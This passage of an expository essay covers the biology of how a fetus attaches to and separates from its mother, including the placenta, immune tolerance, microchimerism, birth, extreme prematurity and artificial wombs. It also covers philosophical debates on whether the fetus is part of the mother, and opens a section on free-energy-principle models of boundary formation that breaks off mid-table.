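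Moving the boundary out to the maternal side of the placenta includes those organs but makes the boundary harder to locate. The Oxford University Press supplement, which draws on the philosopher Elselijn Kingma, argues that no boundary exists there. In the anchoring villi, fetal connective tissue runs into maternal connective tissue. In the walls of the mother's arteries, fetal and maternal cells lie side by side. The placenta eventually detaches at Nitabuch's layer, a band of fibrous deposits that appears late in pregnancy, but this band has no membrane and does not separate fetal cells from maternal ones.

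That argument is convincing for the floor of the placenta. It is weaker for the villi, where the surface of the syncytiotrophoblast separates fetal tissue from maternal blood. That surface is heavily folded but still distinct. A line drawn by the origin of the cells would therefore be sharp over most of its area and blurred where the placenta is anchored. Anatomy alone does not determine whether this blurring makes the fetus part of its mother, and a line between tissues is not necessarily a boundary in the statistical sense.

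### Why the mother's immune system tolerates the fetus

Half of a fetus's genes come from its father, so many of its proteins are foreign to its mother. Her immune system would normally destroy a graft of the child's skin. In 1953, the biologist Peter Medawar asked why it doesn't also destroy the fetus, and one answer he considered was that the mother's immune system becomes inert during pregnancy. Nuño de la Rosa and colleagues describe how this idea led researchers to ask how the fetus suppresses the immune attack they assumed would otherwise occur.

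The mother's immune system still fights infections during pregnancy, and it can attack fetal cells. An Rh-negative woman who carries an Rh-positive fetus may make antibodies against the fetus's red blood cells if some of those cells enter her blood, which happens most often at delivery. In a later pregnancy, those antibodies can cross the placenta and destroy the next fetus's red blood cells. Doctors now prevent most cases with an injection.

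Tolerance instead depends on several local arrangements. The syncytiotrophoblast, which has the most contact with the mother's blood, lacks the tissue-type proteins that T cells use to recognize a foreign graft. The trophoblast cells that invade the womb carry a few of these proteins, but an unusual set, and the immune cells around them mostly help remodel the arteries. Progesterone and oestrogen restrain killer T cells and promote regulatory T cells, which suppress other immune cells.

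Inflammation is also part of a normal pregnancy. Implantation sets off an inflammatory response that loosens the lining of the womb and makes it more receptive. The Oxford University Press supplement describes how this response then stops before it can do harm. Inflammation returns months later and helps to start labour, so in this account the mother's immune system helps both to form the connection with the fetus and to end it.

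### Cells that stay behind

A few whole cells cross the placenta in both directions. The result is microchimerism, in which a person carries a very small number of cells from someone else. In mid-pregnancy, a millilitre of the mother's blood contains roughly one to a few fetal cells among billions of her own.

Some of these cells, or their descendants, last for decades. Researchers usually find them by looking in women for the Y chromosome, which a woman's own cells lack, so they miss cells from daughters. In 1996 Diana Bianchi and colleagues found male DNA among blood-forming cells in six of eight women who had sons and were not pregnant at the time. One had last given birth to a son 27 years earlier. In 2012 William Chan, J. Lee Nelson and colleagues examined the brains of 59 women after death and found male DNA in 63% of them, including one who died at 94. They did not know most of the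 women's pregnancy histories. A son is the most likely source, but an unnoticed miscarriage, a twin brother or a blood transfusion could also explain some cases.

Mothers' cells persist in their children too, and researchers have found them in the blood of healthy adults. In 2008 Jeff Mold and colleagues reported that maternal cells settle in the lymph nodes of the fetus, where they prompt it to make regulatory T cells that restrain attacks on the mother's tissue. Mother and fetus therefore tolerate each other's tissue, and the child's regulatory T cells last at least until early adulthood. Some evidence links the persisting maternal cells to tissue repair and some links them to autoimmune disease, but nobody has established what they do, if anything.

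Mother and child exchange far fewer cells than twins who share a placenta do, but birth does not fully separate the mother's cells from the child's.

### Birth as a sequence

Before birth the lungs contain fluid, and only about a tenth to a fifth of the blood that the fetus's heart pumps goes through them. Some of the rest passes through the foramen ovale, an opening between the two upper chambers of the heart. More takes the ductus arteriosus, a short vessel from the pulmonary artery to the aorta. Another vessel, the ductus venosus, carries blood from the placenta past much of the liver.

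A healthy newborn usually takes a first breath within a minute. Air enters the lungs, the remaining fluid drains into the surrounding tissue, and the vessels of the lungs widen. Much more blood returns from the lungs to the left side of the heart, and the higher pressure there pushes a flap of tissue over the foramen ovale. The ductus arteriosus closes more slowly, normally within one to three days, in response to higher oxygen in the blood and the loss of prostaglandins that the placenta had supplied. Permanent sealing takes weeks, and in about a quarter of adults the flap over the foramen ovale never fuses completely.

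Meanwhile the cord stops working. Cooler air, stretching and rising oxygen make its arteries contract, so it would close on its own within minutes, but midwives and doctors usually clamp and cut it first. If they wait about three minutes, 80 to 100 ml of blood moves from the placenta into a full-term baby, adding around a third to the baby's blood volume. All of that blood was the fetus's own, so the timing of the clamp determines how much of it the baby keeps and how much stays in the placenta, which normally leaves the womb within half an hour of the birth.

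The newborn also has to keep warm. A fetus is about half a degree warmer than its mother and loses its excess heat through the placenta. After birth, the baby's wet skin cools quickly. The baby can hardly shiver and instead burns brown fat, a tissue that turns stored energy directly into heat. This keeps a full-term baby warm if someone dries it, wraps it or holds it against their skin, but not for long in a cold room.

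The fetus's supply of glucose from its mother ends when the cord is clamped. The newborn's blood sugar falls for an hour or two, until its liver releases enough stored glucose to steady it. Feeding can begin within the first hour. The mother first produces small amounts of colostrum, a thick early milk, and her milk comes in fully two to four days after birth.

### What the newborn still borrows

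The IgG that crossed the placenta keeps protecting the child after birth. Its concentration halves about every three to four weeks, and most of it is gone by six to twelve months. Doctors usually give the first measles vaccine no earlier than nine months, partly because the mother's antibodies can neutralize the vaccine in a younger baby. A full-term infant also has a store of iron from the mother that lasts about six months.

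Breast milk replaces some of what the placenta supplied. The Oxford University Press supplement notes that it contains antibodies, living immune cells and bacteria as well as food. Most of the antibodies are immunoglobulin A, a different type from those that cross the placenta. They protect the lining of the gut, and few enter the baby's blood. Formula can replace the food but not the antibodies or the cells. Because anyone can give formula, a newborn still depends on other people but no longer on one particular person's body.

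### How early a fetus can live apart

Birth at the usual time makes it look as if a fetus becomes able to live separately at a fixed age. Very early births show how much that age depends on the care available. (Ages here are in weeks since the last menstrual period.)

Survival at 22 weeks varies widely between places. Williams, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Geographic Variation in Active Perinatal Management and Outcomes for Extremely Preterm Infants*, counted 197 live births at that age in New South Wales between 2011 and 2019. Doctors gave active treatment to five of the infants, and none survived. In Japan, doctors treated 85% of such infants between 2018 and 2020, and 63% of those treated survived, according to De Bie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Womb Technology for Extremely Premature Neonates*. Five treated infants are too few to show what was possible in New South Wales,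 and hospitals that treat selectively may choose the strongest babies. Changes within one country are more informative, and in Sweden survival at 22 weeks rose from 10% to 39% in about a decade as doctors intervened more often.

The limit has since moved below 22 weeks. *Outcomes of Infants Born at 21 Weeks’ Gestational Age* (Hyland, Mat and colleagues, 2025) covers every live birth at 21 weeks in one Iowa hospital over 15 years. Doctors tried to resuscitate 17 of the 22 infants. Of those 17, six went home, one was still in hospital when the study ended, and ten died, including all three whom doctors tried to resuscitate before 2020. A gestational age of 21 weeks is about 19 weeks after fertilization, slightly earlier than the usual range for the limit of viability.

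The seven survivors left their mothers' bodies in minutes, but the other changes of birth took months. They needed a breathing tube for a median of 76 days. All seven needed drugs to close the ductus arteriosus, and five also needed a procedure. Six went home at about six months of age, still on extra oxygen. Abdulraheem (2026), in *Artificial Placenta and Partial Ectogenesis for Extremely Preterm Infants*, attributes much of the harm of extreme prematurity to the sudden switch from placenta to lungs before the lungs are ready.

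Artificial wombs are meant to postpone that switch. In 1958, Björn Westin and colleagues connected seven human fetuses, all too young to survive, to a machine that oxygenated their blood and kept them alive for up to 12 hours. The first lasting success came with lambs, in Partridge, Davey and colleagues' *An extra-uterine system to physiologically support the extreme premature lamb* (2017). They sealed each lamb in a bag of artificial amniotic fluid and connected the vessels of its umbilical cord to an oxygenator. The lamb's own heart, rather than a pump, pushed blood through the oxygenator, as it does through a placenta. Eight lambs lived on the final version of the system for 20 to 28 days. The longest runs ended because the research protocol allowed no more than four weeks.

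Daily ultrasound showed that all three fetal bypasses stayed open. The lambs grew wool, opened their eyes and made breathing movements in the fluid, and their lungs matured on schedule. They had left their mothers without going through the changes of birth. Eduard Gratacós, who leads a similar project in Barcelona, says in elDiarioAR's *El médico que persigue la primera placenta artificial del mundo* that the aim is to keep a baby who has been born as if it were still unborn. The hardest step is the transfer, because the cord starts to close when it is exposed to the outside world. Onda Cero's *Así funciona la placenta artificial que busca evitar secuelas en prematuros extremos* reports that his team has to keep the cord warm and handle it very gently.

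Later experiments used younger animals. The lambs in the 2017 study had lungs like those of a human fetus at 23 or 24 weeks, but they weighed two or three times as much and had more mature brains. *Assessment of extremely premature lambs supported by the Extrauterine Environment* (Peers de Nieuwburgh, Dave and colleagues, 2024) used lambs starting at 90 to 95 days of a pregnancy that lasts about 145. Ten lambs reached the planned end of the study, after 10 to 21 days. Four others died within eight days, two of them probably because they kicked and stretched the short cord until its vein went into spasm. The younger lambs also regulated the flow through the circuit less well, so the researchers had to restrict it with a clamp.

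None of these machines replaces everything a mother's body does. The Philadelphia researchers, who did both studies, gave their lambs a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production and transfused adult blood into some of them. In a system built by a Japanese and Australian group, lambs of about 650 g survived for up to two weeks, but their lungs, livers and kidneys were lighter than normal. De Bie and colleagues suggest that one cause may be the loss of growth factors that normally come from the placenta and amniotic fluid. So a lamb in a bag is separated from its mother but still depends on outside support for everything it depended on before.

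The Barcelona group has also reached 21 days. One of its sheep, Gaia, was 13 months old and developing normally in July 2026, according to El Periódico's *La investigación fetal avanza en Barcelona*. The group plans its first human trial for late 2028 or early 2029, as El Español reports in *La incubadora líquida que reproduce las funciones del útero materno para neonatos*. Results in humans could be worse than in lambs because the part of the brain that often bleeds in very premature babies matures earlier in sheep. The lambs also came from healthy pregnancies, whereas extremely premature births often follow an infection or a failing placenta.

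The table compares the usual timing in a full-term infant with what Hyland and colleagues recorded in the seven infants who survived birth at 21 weeks.

| Separation | Full-term infant | Pace | Survivors born at 21 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood stops flowing through the placenta | Within minutes | Abrupt | Within minutes |
| Lungs take over from the placenta | First breath usually within a minute | Abrupt | Off the breathing tube at a median of 80 days |
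| Ductus arteriosus closes | 1 to 3 days, with permanent sealing in weeks | Days to weeks | Drugs for all seven, plus a procedure for five |
| Cord stump falls off | 1 to 2 weeks | Weeks | Not reported |
| Food comes entirely through the gut | From the first day | Abrupt | Median of 45 days |
| Body keeps itself warm | Starts within minutes, but needs help from others for months | Gradual | Not reported |
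| Mother's IgG disappears | 6 to 12 months | Months | Not reported |
| Immune protection from milk ends | When breastfeeding stops | Months to years | Not reported |
| Exchanged cells disappear | Decades, if ever | May never finish | Not reported |

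## Whether the fetus is inside the mother or part of her

Philosophers who agree about the anatomy of pregnancy still disagree about whether the fetus is part of the pregnant organism. On the containment view, the fetus is inside the organism but not part of it, like a swallowed ring. On the parthood view, the fetus is, like a kidney, part of the organism, and remains so until birth. Anyone applying a boundary model to pregnancy needs to know whether to draw boundaries around two organisms or one.

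The dispute is about organisms and doesn't settle whether a fetus is a person. BMJ's *Metaphysics and reproductive ethics* (2026) argues that no metaphysical view of pregnancy commits anyone to a particular ethical position.

### Smith and Brogaard's case for day 16

Smith and Brogaard's *Sixteen Days* (2003) gives the most detailed version of the containment view. They list twelve conditions for being a human being and look for the stage at which a normally developing embryo first meets all of them. The list starts from Aristotle's idea of a substance, a thing that exists in its own right and stays the same thing while its qualities change.

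| Conditions | What they require | What fails them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6: a substance | It can change, stays the same thing for as long as it exists, takes up space, has a complete external boundary of its own, has no gaps between its parts, and needs no other thing to carry it | A jazz band, which has gaps; a cat's tail still on the cat, which has no complete boundary; a smile, which needs a face |
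| 7 to 10: a relatively isolated causal system | A covering encloses and shields nearly all of it, its inner processes stay within a safe range, and it can restore that range and repair the covering | A block of ice |
| 11: non-divisible | It cannot, by itself, split into two things that each meet conditions 1 to 10 | An amoeba |
| 12: maximal | It is not part of a larger thing that meets conditions 1 to 11, unless it occupies that thing as a tenant occupies a niche | A person's heart |

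A fertilized egg meets the first ten conditions. Smith and Brogaard deny that it is already a human being because it is bound to divide almost at once, and they hold that a cell that divides ceases to exist and leaves two new cells. From then until gastrulation, they argue, there is a cluster of cells that has no mechanism for restoring itself as a whole and can still form twins. During gastrulation, which they place at about days 14 to 16, the cells become one body with a head end, a back, a belly and an edge that separates it from the surrounding tissue. Twinning is then no longer possible, so they conclude that a human being begins on day 16.

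They also rule out every later stage as the point when a human being begins to exist. The brain develops too gradually to mark a single moment. Viability depends partly on the care available, so a fetus can become viable without changing, just as a basketball player can stop being the tallest on her team because someone taller joins. Birth, in their view, only moves a human being who already exists.

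Smith and Brogaard accept that causal isolation comes in degrees, but they hold that, except during very brief transitions, a thing either is a substance or isn't. An amoeba that has almost finished dividing is already two causal systems to a large degree, yet it remains one substance until the last thread of matter breaks. They think the embryo becomes unified almost as suddenly, like two drops of water merging.

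The biology supports this only in part. A half-sized bird blastoderm can restore its normal proportions before the primitive streak appears, which looks like the self-restoring mechanism that they say is missing before gastrulation. The change also takes hours in chicks, because suppression first stops the tissue from forming a second embryo, and the tissue loses the ability to form one only later. Condition 11 concerns only divisions that happen without intervention, so under it the individual would begin at the earlier step.

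They concede that the possibility of twinning is not decisive on its own. An amoeba that could divide but hasn't is still one amoeba. Someone could therefore hold that a human being exists before gastrulation, if they accept that human beings, like amoebae, can start out divisible. Day 16 is then the latest date their argument allows, and the case against an earlier date depends on their reading of the biology.

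### The tenant and the niche

Condition 12 would exclude even a well-formed embryo if it were part of its mother. Smith and Brogaard argue that it is not:

1. A tenant shares no parts and no boundary with its niche, and air, liquid or some other medium separates the two.
2. The fetus floats in fluid, and whatever passes between it and its mother crosses a liquid-filled space, with no membrane that belongs to both.
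3. The fetus is therefore a tenant in a niche, not part of its mother.

Smith and Brogaard's "Sixteen Days" argues that the fetus is inside the mother but not part of her. It compares the fetus to a tub of yogurt in a refrigerator and to a young kangaroo in its mother's pouch, and it compares birth to an astronaut leaving her spaceship.

One objection is that a fetus can't live without its mother, whereas a tenant can live without a particular house. Smith and Brogaard reply by distinguishing two kinds of dependence. A smile depends on one particular face, while a fetus needs a source of warmth, food and oxygen, which doesn't have to be its mother. The lambs that lived for weeks in artificial wombs support this for the later part of pregnancy. But a kidney can also survive a move to another body, even though it was part of the first one, so the ability to live elsewhere is compatible with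 both views.

Premise 2 is the weak point. Smith and Brogaard distinguish a "bona fide" boundary, which follows a real break in matter, from a "fiat" boundary, which people draw where there is no such break, such as the edge of a postal district. They accept that the fetus is not a tenant if the boundary between it and its mother is fiat. In *Lady Parts*, Elselijn Kingma (2018) argues that this boundary is fiat, because every plausible edge of the fetus crosses continuous tissue in the cord or the placenta. She adds that the fluid around most of the fetus proves little, since the heart and lungs also sit in fluid-filled cavities and are attached by a stalk.

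Smith and Brogaard's definition allows for small openings such as the mouth and nostrils, so a defender might argue that it also allows for the floor of the placenta, which is tiny compared with the surface of the placenta's villi. But a cat's tail also joins the cat over a small fraction of its surface, and Smith and Brogaard count an attached tail as part of the cat. The floor of the placenta also differs from an open mouth in that it leads into another body's living tissue rather than into air.

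Smith and Brogaard's treatment of conjoined twins offers a better defence. Conjoined twins share part of their surface, so together they are one substance by condition 4, yet Smith and Brogaard count them as two human beings. This is consistent because they present the conditions as sufficient for being a human being in normal development, not as necessary for every human being. A fetus could likewise be a human being without being a separate substance. This would preserve the claim that human beings exist before birth, but not the argument for day 16, which depends on the embryo meeting every condition by then.

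### How one organism becomes two

Hardly anyone disputes that there is one organism before a pregnancy and usually at least two afterwards. Kingma therefore asks when one organism becomes two. Philosophers had usually asked when a new organism comes into existence, as if the number rose from zero to one, and had looked for the answer in the embryo alone. Kingma's question also requires an account of how the embryo is related to its mother. Since the question is about organisms, the answer should hold for mice and seals as well as people.

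Her main case for the parthood view is in a second paper, *Were You a Part of Your Mother?*. She argues that the fetus meets four criteria that biologists and philosophers of biology use to decide what belongs to an organism. She claims only that meeting all four is a strong initial reason to count something as a part, not that any one of them is necessary or sufficient.

Physical continuity, which already raised a problem for the tenant comparison, is one criterion for whether the fetus is part of the mother. A related criterion is whether it belongs to her internal environment, which a mammal keeps within narrow limits of temperature, acidity and so on. The fetus lies within this environment and relies on the mother's body to maintain it, but it also regulates some things itself, such as its blood sugar late in pregnancy. Kingma replies that this doesn't stop it from being part of her,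 because organs also regulate their own conditions. The testes stay cooler than the rest of the body, and a barrier keeps many substances in the blood out of the brain.

The criterion of metabolic and functional integration is met when the parts work together towards the organism's survival and reproduction. The mother's heart pumps more blood during pregnancy, and her body probably evolved to make such changes because they help her leave offspring. Kingma argues that gestation is therefore something her body is organized to do, even though it puts her survival at some risk. Male deer also risk their survival for reproduction when they grow large antlers and fight with them.

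Competition between mother and fetus is a more serious difficulty. Nuño de la Rosa and colleagues summarize the biologist David Haig's conflict hypothesis. On this hypothesis, a fetus is less closely related to its mother's future children than she is, because they may have different fathers. Natural selection should then favour fetal genes that draw more food from her than is best for her own reproduction. The main evidence is that some genes in the placenta work differently depending on which parent they came from. Other models explain this difference as a result of maternal and fetal genes evolving to suit each other.

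Kingma points out that muscles and gut also compete for oxygen, and that pregnancy is notable for how well mother and fetus contain their competition. As she recognizes, the comparison is only partial, because muscle and gut normally share a genome, while mother and fetus share only about half of theirs. In *Evolutionary Versus Physiological Individuals*, Grose concludes that mother and fetus are two individuals by evolutionary criteria but one by physiological and immunological criteria. If so, the parthood view depends on first deciding which kind of individual an organism is.

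The philosopher Eric Olson put a different objection to Kingma. A tapeworm also lives inside its host, feeds through the host's metabolism and avoids attack by the immune system, but few people would call it part of the host. Kingma answers that a mother's body works to produce and sustain a fetus, whereas a host's body does not work to produce tapeworms. This is a good reply, but it relies mostly on function. If a tapeworm can come close to meeting the other three criteria without being a part, those criteria can't establish much by themselves.

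Immune tolerance is probably the weakest of the four. The mother's immune system tolerates the fetus largely because the placenta shields fetal tissue from it, and Kingma compares the placenta to the barrier that protects the brain. But the fact that a body can shield one of its own parts doesn't show that everything it shields is a part.

She has stronger answers to some common objections. A fetus has different genes from its mother, but a transplanted kidney also has different genes from its recipient and still becomes part of that person. A fetus will later live separately, but so will a new plant budding from a strawberry, which is part of the parent plant until then.

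Many people also find it obvious that one human being can't be part of another. Philosophers sometimes defend a general rule that nothing can be part of another thing of the same kind, so no cat can be part of another cat. Without this rule, there might seem to be thousands of cats wherever there is one, because a cat minus any one of its hairs is itself very like a cat. Kingma replies that philosophers devised the rule to exclude these surplus cats. The kitten inside a pregnant cat is not surplus in that sense, and anyone who uses the rule to show that the kitten isn't part of the cat has assumed the answer.

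On her account, birth ends the physical connection, the shared internal environment and most of the immune arrangement. Metabolic integration drops sharply but continues to a small degree, because mother and baby jointly regulate the supply of milk. She concludes that parthood ends at birth. However, "birth" can mean either leaving the mother's body or the physiological change from fetus to newborn, which Kingma and Finn (2020) discuss separately. A lamb that surgeons move to an artificial womb would stop being part of its mother when they detach it, weeks before it breathes air.

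Two things can share a part without either being part of the other, as semi-detached houses share a wall, so showing that the fetus is not merely contained in the mother does not show that it is part of her. *Beyond Containment and Parthood* defends an overlap view, on which the fetus and the pregnant person are two organisms that share the placenta. This fits the fact that the placenta forms from both fetal and maternal tissue. But the fetus also relies on its mother's lungs, gut and kidneys, so anyone who holds the overlap view has to explain why the placenta counts as shared and these organs do not.

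### Whether a part can also be an organism

If the fetus is part of its mother, it may or may not be an organism as well. In *Lady Parts*, Kingma shows what follows if we keep the common assumption that mammals are separate individuals:

1. No organism can be part of another organism of the same kind.
2. A fetus is part of a pregnant organism of the same kind.
3. A fetus is therefore not an organism, and a new organism begins at birth.

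She presents this view as a consequence of Smith and Brogaard's framework, which she does not endorse. The view makes organisms easy to count and ties their beginning to a recognizable event. But it implies that a newborn is not the same organism as the fetus a minute earlier, even though its mother seems to be holding what she was pregnant with.

The alternative is to give up premise 1 and allow one organism to be part of another. Kingma says we would then have to drop the requirements for a complete boundary and an enclosing membrane, and relax the ones about self-maintenance. But by those standards a kidney would qualify as an organism almost as well as a fetus, since it has a covering, regulates some of its own conditions and repairs some of its own damage. We might distinguish the fetus by its disposition to become a free-standing organism, but some fetuses cannot survive birth, and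 others survive only with medical help. Kingma thinks a refined version of this proposal is the most promising but says nobody has worked it out.

The number of organisms in a pregnancy might also be indefinite, just as there is no single answer to how many crowns the Pope is wearing when the papal crown itself consists of three crowns. The organism may also begin earlier than day 16. Kingma notes that Smith and Brogaard reached that date by looking only at the cells that form the baby's body. If the placenta belongs to the fetus, the organism could have begun by day 4 or 5, when the embryo's outer cells have already specialized for implantation.

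Boyle (2025), in *Lady parts and baby parts*, argues that on metabolic accounts, which define organisms by their metabolism, a fetus can't be both an organism and roughly baby-shaped, as common sense holds. Either it is not an organism, or it is much larger than we suppose and overlaps its mother to a great extent, perhaps completely. She expects other accounts of organisms to raise problems for the common-sense view too.

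The physiology suggests how such a problem can arise, though it may not arise this way in Boyle's argument. Suppose an organism includes everything that keeps its metabolism going. The baby-shaped body does not take in oxygen from the air, digest its own food or dispose of most of its waste. A system that does all of this has to include the placenta and the mother's lungs, gut and kidneys, and by then it includes most of the mother.

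Without some limit, this reasoning would extend the boundaries of adults as well. A patient on dialysis depends on a machine to clean their blood, and all of us depend on plants for oxygen, but few people would say that the machine is part of the patient or that the plants are part of us. A metabolic account therefore has to distinguish the organs that carry out an organism's metabolism from the outside things that supply it. Critch's definition allows this distinction because influence that enters through the passive boundary leaves the boundary intact. Someone who adopts it could accept that the mother's lungs oxygenate the fetus's blood and still deny that they are part of the fetus. But this only helps if the fetus has such a boundary, and a metabolic theorist might reply that whether something is part of an organism depends on the metabolic work it does, however its influence enters.

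### Whether anything survives birth

In *Was I Ever a Fetus?* and *The Human Animal* (both 1997), Olson distinguishes three questions: when a human organism begins, when it becomes a person, and whether each of us is an organism. He holds that each of us is an organism, a position called animalism. On this view, "person" describes a stage of an organism's life, as "child" does, and someone can exist before becoming a person. If our existence instead required continuous memory or thought, none of us would ever have been an early fetus, and we would have to explain what happened to the fetus when we came into existence.

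Animalists have said little about whether one human organism can be part of another. Kingma points out that if they accept the parthood view, and we are organisms that were once fetuses, then each of us was literally part of our mother. Olson's account is also asymmetric, as Smith and Brogaard note, crediting the philosopher David Hershenov. Olson dates an organism's death by the destruction of the brainstem, but its beginning by the primitive streak, which appears weeks before the brainstem exists.

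Wilde (2026), in *Surviving Birth in One Piece*, objects that the parthood view can't easily make the fetus and the newborn the same individual. Before birth there is a baby that has a placenta and is part of a larger organism, and afterwards there is a baby that has no placenta and isn't part of a larger organism. Neither change by itself shows that they are different individuals. Children survive the loss of their milk teeth, and most people would say that a transplanted kidney is the same kidney before and after the operation. The objection is strong only against someone who adds that a substance can't be part of another substance. Wilde treats the claim that a new organism begins at birth as Kingma's own position, but Kingma derives it from that extra rule and then explores what follows without the rule.

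According to Wilde, Anne Sophie Meincke (2022) argues that only the whole made up of mother and fetus meets Kingma's four criteria, not the fetus alone. If she is right, the criteria don't make the fetus an organism, even if organisms can be parts of other organisms.

Meincke proposes that organisms are processes, not substances. On her view, an organism lasts only as long as it metabolizes, just as a flame lasts only as long as it burns. A pregnant organism is a process dividing into two branches, so it is something between one and two individuals. The fetus and the baby belong to the same branch, so they can be identical even though the fetus is not yet a full individual. This view fits the fact that the separations around birth happen at very different speeds. But "between one and two" remains a metaphor until someone can measure how far the branching has gone.

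Wilde has three objections to the process view:

- An organism can have eight fingers and two thumbs, and it is hard to see how a process could. He takes this one from the philosopher David Wiggins.
- If an organism is nothing more than its present interactions, it has no unused potential and could never do anything new.
- If the identity of every process consists in change, nothing distinguishes one process from another unless processes have boundaries.

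The point about fingers may show only that our language suits things better than processes. The argument about potential depends on limiting a process to what it is doing at one instant, but processes last, and the state of a fire at one moment affects what it can burn next. The demand for boundaries is harder to meet. A process theorist who says that a pregnancy has two branches has to explain what makes them two, and will probably need the same facts about connection and regulation that the other views use.

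In place of both views, Wilde suggests that one subject exists throughout, first as a fetus and later as a person. He takes from the philosopher Graham Harman the idea of an object as more than its components or its effects, and from Jacques Derrida the idea that the past survives in the present as traces. On this account, the newborn must be the same subject as the fetus, but it does not explain what makes them the same or when the subject begins. Identical twins would be a difficult case because both carry traces of the same early embryo.

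Nuño de la Rosa and colleagues see pregnancy as a new relationship that evolved in one group of mammals. They argue that biologists have too often treated it as if the egg had just moved inside the mother and she were its container. They call the pregnant female a "historical individual", meaning one that has to persist continuously and can't be exchanged for anything else. They say this kind of individuality can coexist with physiological, evolutionary and ecological kinds, so it doesn't rule out the other counts. Their account helps explain how pregnancy evolved, but not when a particular child begins.

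### How the views count

| View | Individuals before birth | When the second begins | Is the change sharp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment (Smith and Brogaard) | Two from the third week | About day 16 | Yes, almost instantaneous |
| Parthood, if organisms can't be parts of organisms (Kingma's first option) | One | At birth | Yes |
| Parthood, if they can (Kingma's second option) | Two, one of them part of the other, or no definite number | Unsettled, perhaps by day 4 or 5 | Unsettled |
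| Overlap (*Beyond Containment and Parthood*) | Two, sharing the placenta | Before birth | Depends on when the fetus becomes an organism |
| Metabolic, if the fetus is not an organism (Boyle's first option) | One | Not before birth | Depends on how metabolism becomes independent |
| Metabolic, if the fetus is an organism (Boyle's second option) | Two, overlapping greatly or completely | Before birth | Depends on the metabolic account |
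| Process (Meincke) | Between one and two | No single moment | No |
| Historical individual (Nuño de la Rosa and colleagues) | One historical individual, alongside other ways of counting | Does not address this | Does not address this |
| One lasting subject (Wilde) | Two, by implication | Before birth, with no date given | Left open |

None of these counts of organisms gives the number of agents. On Smith and Brogaard's view, there are two organisms by day 16, but the embryo has no working nervous system and controls no movements, so there is only one agent. If an organism begins only at birth, there is one organism in the last weeks of pregnancy, but it contains two brains, and each moves its own set of limbs. Whether the fetus is then a second agent depends on how far its own state and perceptions determine what it does, and they can do so to the same degree whether or not it is part of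 its mother.

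## Statistical models of how a boundary forms and is shared in pregnancy

Philosophers of pregnancy start with an existing mother and fetus and ask how many organisms they make up. Researchers who work with Karl Friston's free energy principle have tried to model an earlier step, in which many small bounded things come to share one larger boundary. They have simulated this step with small groups of cells, but their work on pregnancy so far only describes it in the principle's terms.

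### What the free energy principle claims

Living things keep returning to a narrow range of conditions. A person's temperature stays near 37 °C, whereas a nonliving object could have almost any temperature. Let p(s) be the probability of a reading s from a person's internal sensors, based on how often that reading occurs in living people. The surprise of s is −ln p(s), which is small for common readings and large for rare ones. In Friston's theory, staying alive means keeping surprise low on average.

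An organism usually can't calculate p(s), because it would have to add up every outside cause that might have produced the reading. The theory therefore uses a substitute called variational free energy, which is never smaller than surprise. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, break it into two terms:

free energy = surprise + D(q ‖ p)

Here p gives the true probabilities of the possible outside causes, given the state of the blanket, and q is the guess about those causes that corresponds to the system's internal state. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero when q equals p. Changing the internal state can reduce D by improving the guess, which the theory treats as perception. Changing the active states can reduce surprise by altering what the senses pick up, which the theory treats as action. For example, someone who feels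 cold can conclude that a window is open, or can get up and close it.

The principle applies only to systems with a Markov blanket. The blanket gives a four-part division that matches Critch's: internal states are the viscera, sensory states the passive boundary, active states the active boundary, and external states the environment. Internal and active states respond to each other and to sensory states, but not directly to external states. Such a system only behaves as if it were making the inferences Friston attributes to it. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (Palacios, Razi and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a folding protein, which moves as if it were trying to lower its energy. When these researchers write about a cell's "beliefs", they mean quantities in the cell that a mathematician can read as probabilities.

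Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that the free energy principle applies even to a pair of coupled pendulums, which is not normally considered an agent. They call a system autonomous only if it can also change how it is coupled to its surroundings. On their account, a fetus would need this ability as well as a Markov blanket to be a separate agent.

### Eight cells and a target body

In *Knowing one's place*, Friston, Levin and colleagues (2015) asked how identical cells could arrange themselves into a body. A cell can use signals from its neighbours to find its place, but the neighbours can't send the right signals until they have found theirs.

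The simulation starts with eight cells at the same point on a flat surface. Each cell has its own blanket, whose sensory states are the chemical concentrations the cell detects and whose active states are its movements and its release of four chemicals. The other cells make up most of its environment. The modellers give every cell the same description of a finished body with a head, a trunk and a tail, which they compare to a genetic code. The description specifies eight locations and what a cell should release and detect at each one, but no cell starts with information about which location is its own.

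Four things then happen together at each step:

1. The cell has eight numbers, one for each place, which a standard formula turns into probabilities that it belongs there.
2. It averages the signals expected at the eight places, weighted by those probabilities. The result is its prediction.
3. The difference between this prediction and what the cell detects is the prediction error.
4. The probabilities shift in the direction that shrinks the error. The cell also moves along the chemical gradients to shrink it, and adjusts what it releases to match the prediction.

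Under the model's assumptions, reducing the prediction error also reduces free energy. Friston and colleagues point out that the causes in a cell's model don't have to exist, as long as action can bring about the expected sensations. No body exists when the simulation begins, and the predictions come true because all the cells act on them.

The main run lasted 32 steps, each representing several minutes. The cells spread out and settled into types at about the eighth step. Their total free energy rose briefly because they dispersed too quickly at first, then fell sharply. When the modellers stopped the run, the head, trunk and tail were recognizable. A few cells still had identities split between neighbouring segments, but none were split between head and tail.

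In another run, the modellers cut the half-formed body in two after eight steps, copied the cells in each half and continued. Both halves rebuilt the whole body, though the head half took longer. This resembles the result of cutting an early chick embryo, but the modellers ran the two halves separately, so they had set the number of bodies in advance. The simulation contains nothing like the suppression that limits an uncut chick embryo to one body.

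The cells also responded to a chemical gradient across the surface that none of them produced. When the modellers suppressed it, the cells didn't travel far enough and their places stayed unresolved. When they increased the cells' vertical sensitivity to it, the body came out squashed. The modellers say the gradient isn't strictly necessary, but makes the result more reliable with more than four cells and determines which way the body faces. Some of the information that shaped the body therefore came from its environment.

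The simulation began with the body's layout in the cells' starting beliefs and a boundary around each cell. It determined only which cell would go where, and didn't test whether the finished body has its own Markov blanket. *Active inference, morphogenesis, and computational psychiatry* uses the same kind of target layout and also leaves out cell division, so it doesn't fill this gap.

### Sixteen cells that form a blanket

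Palacios and colleagues removed the target body. In their simulation, sixteen cells can each become one of three types, called internal, active and sensory after the parts of a blanket around the whole group. Each type releases its own chemical. Every cell starts with the same table of what a cell of each type should detect from the others, where 1 means that it expects the signal and 0 that it doesn't:

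| Type of cell | Signal from internal cells | Signal from active cells | Signal from sensory cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Active | 1 | 1 | 1 |
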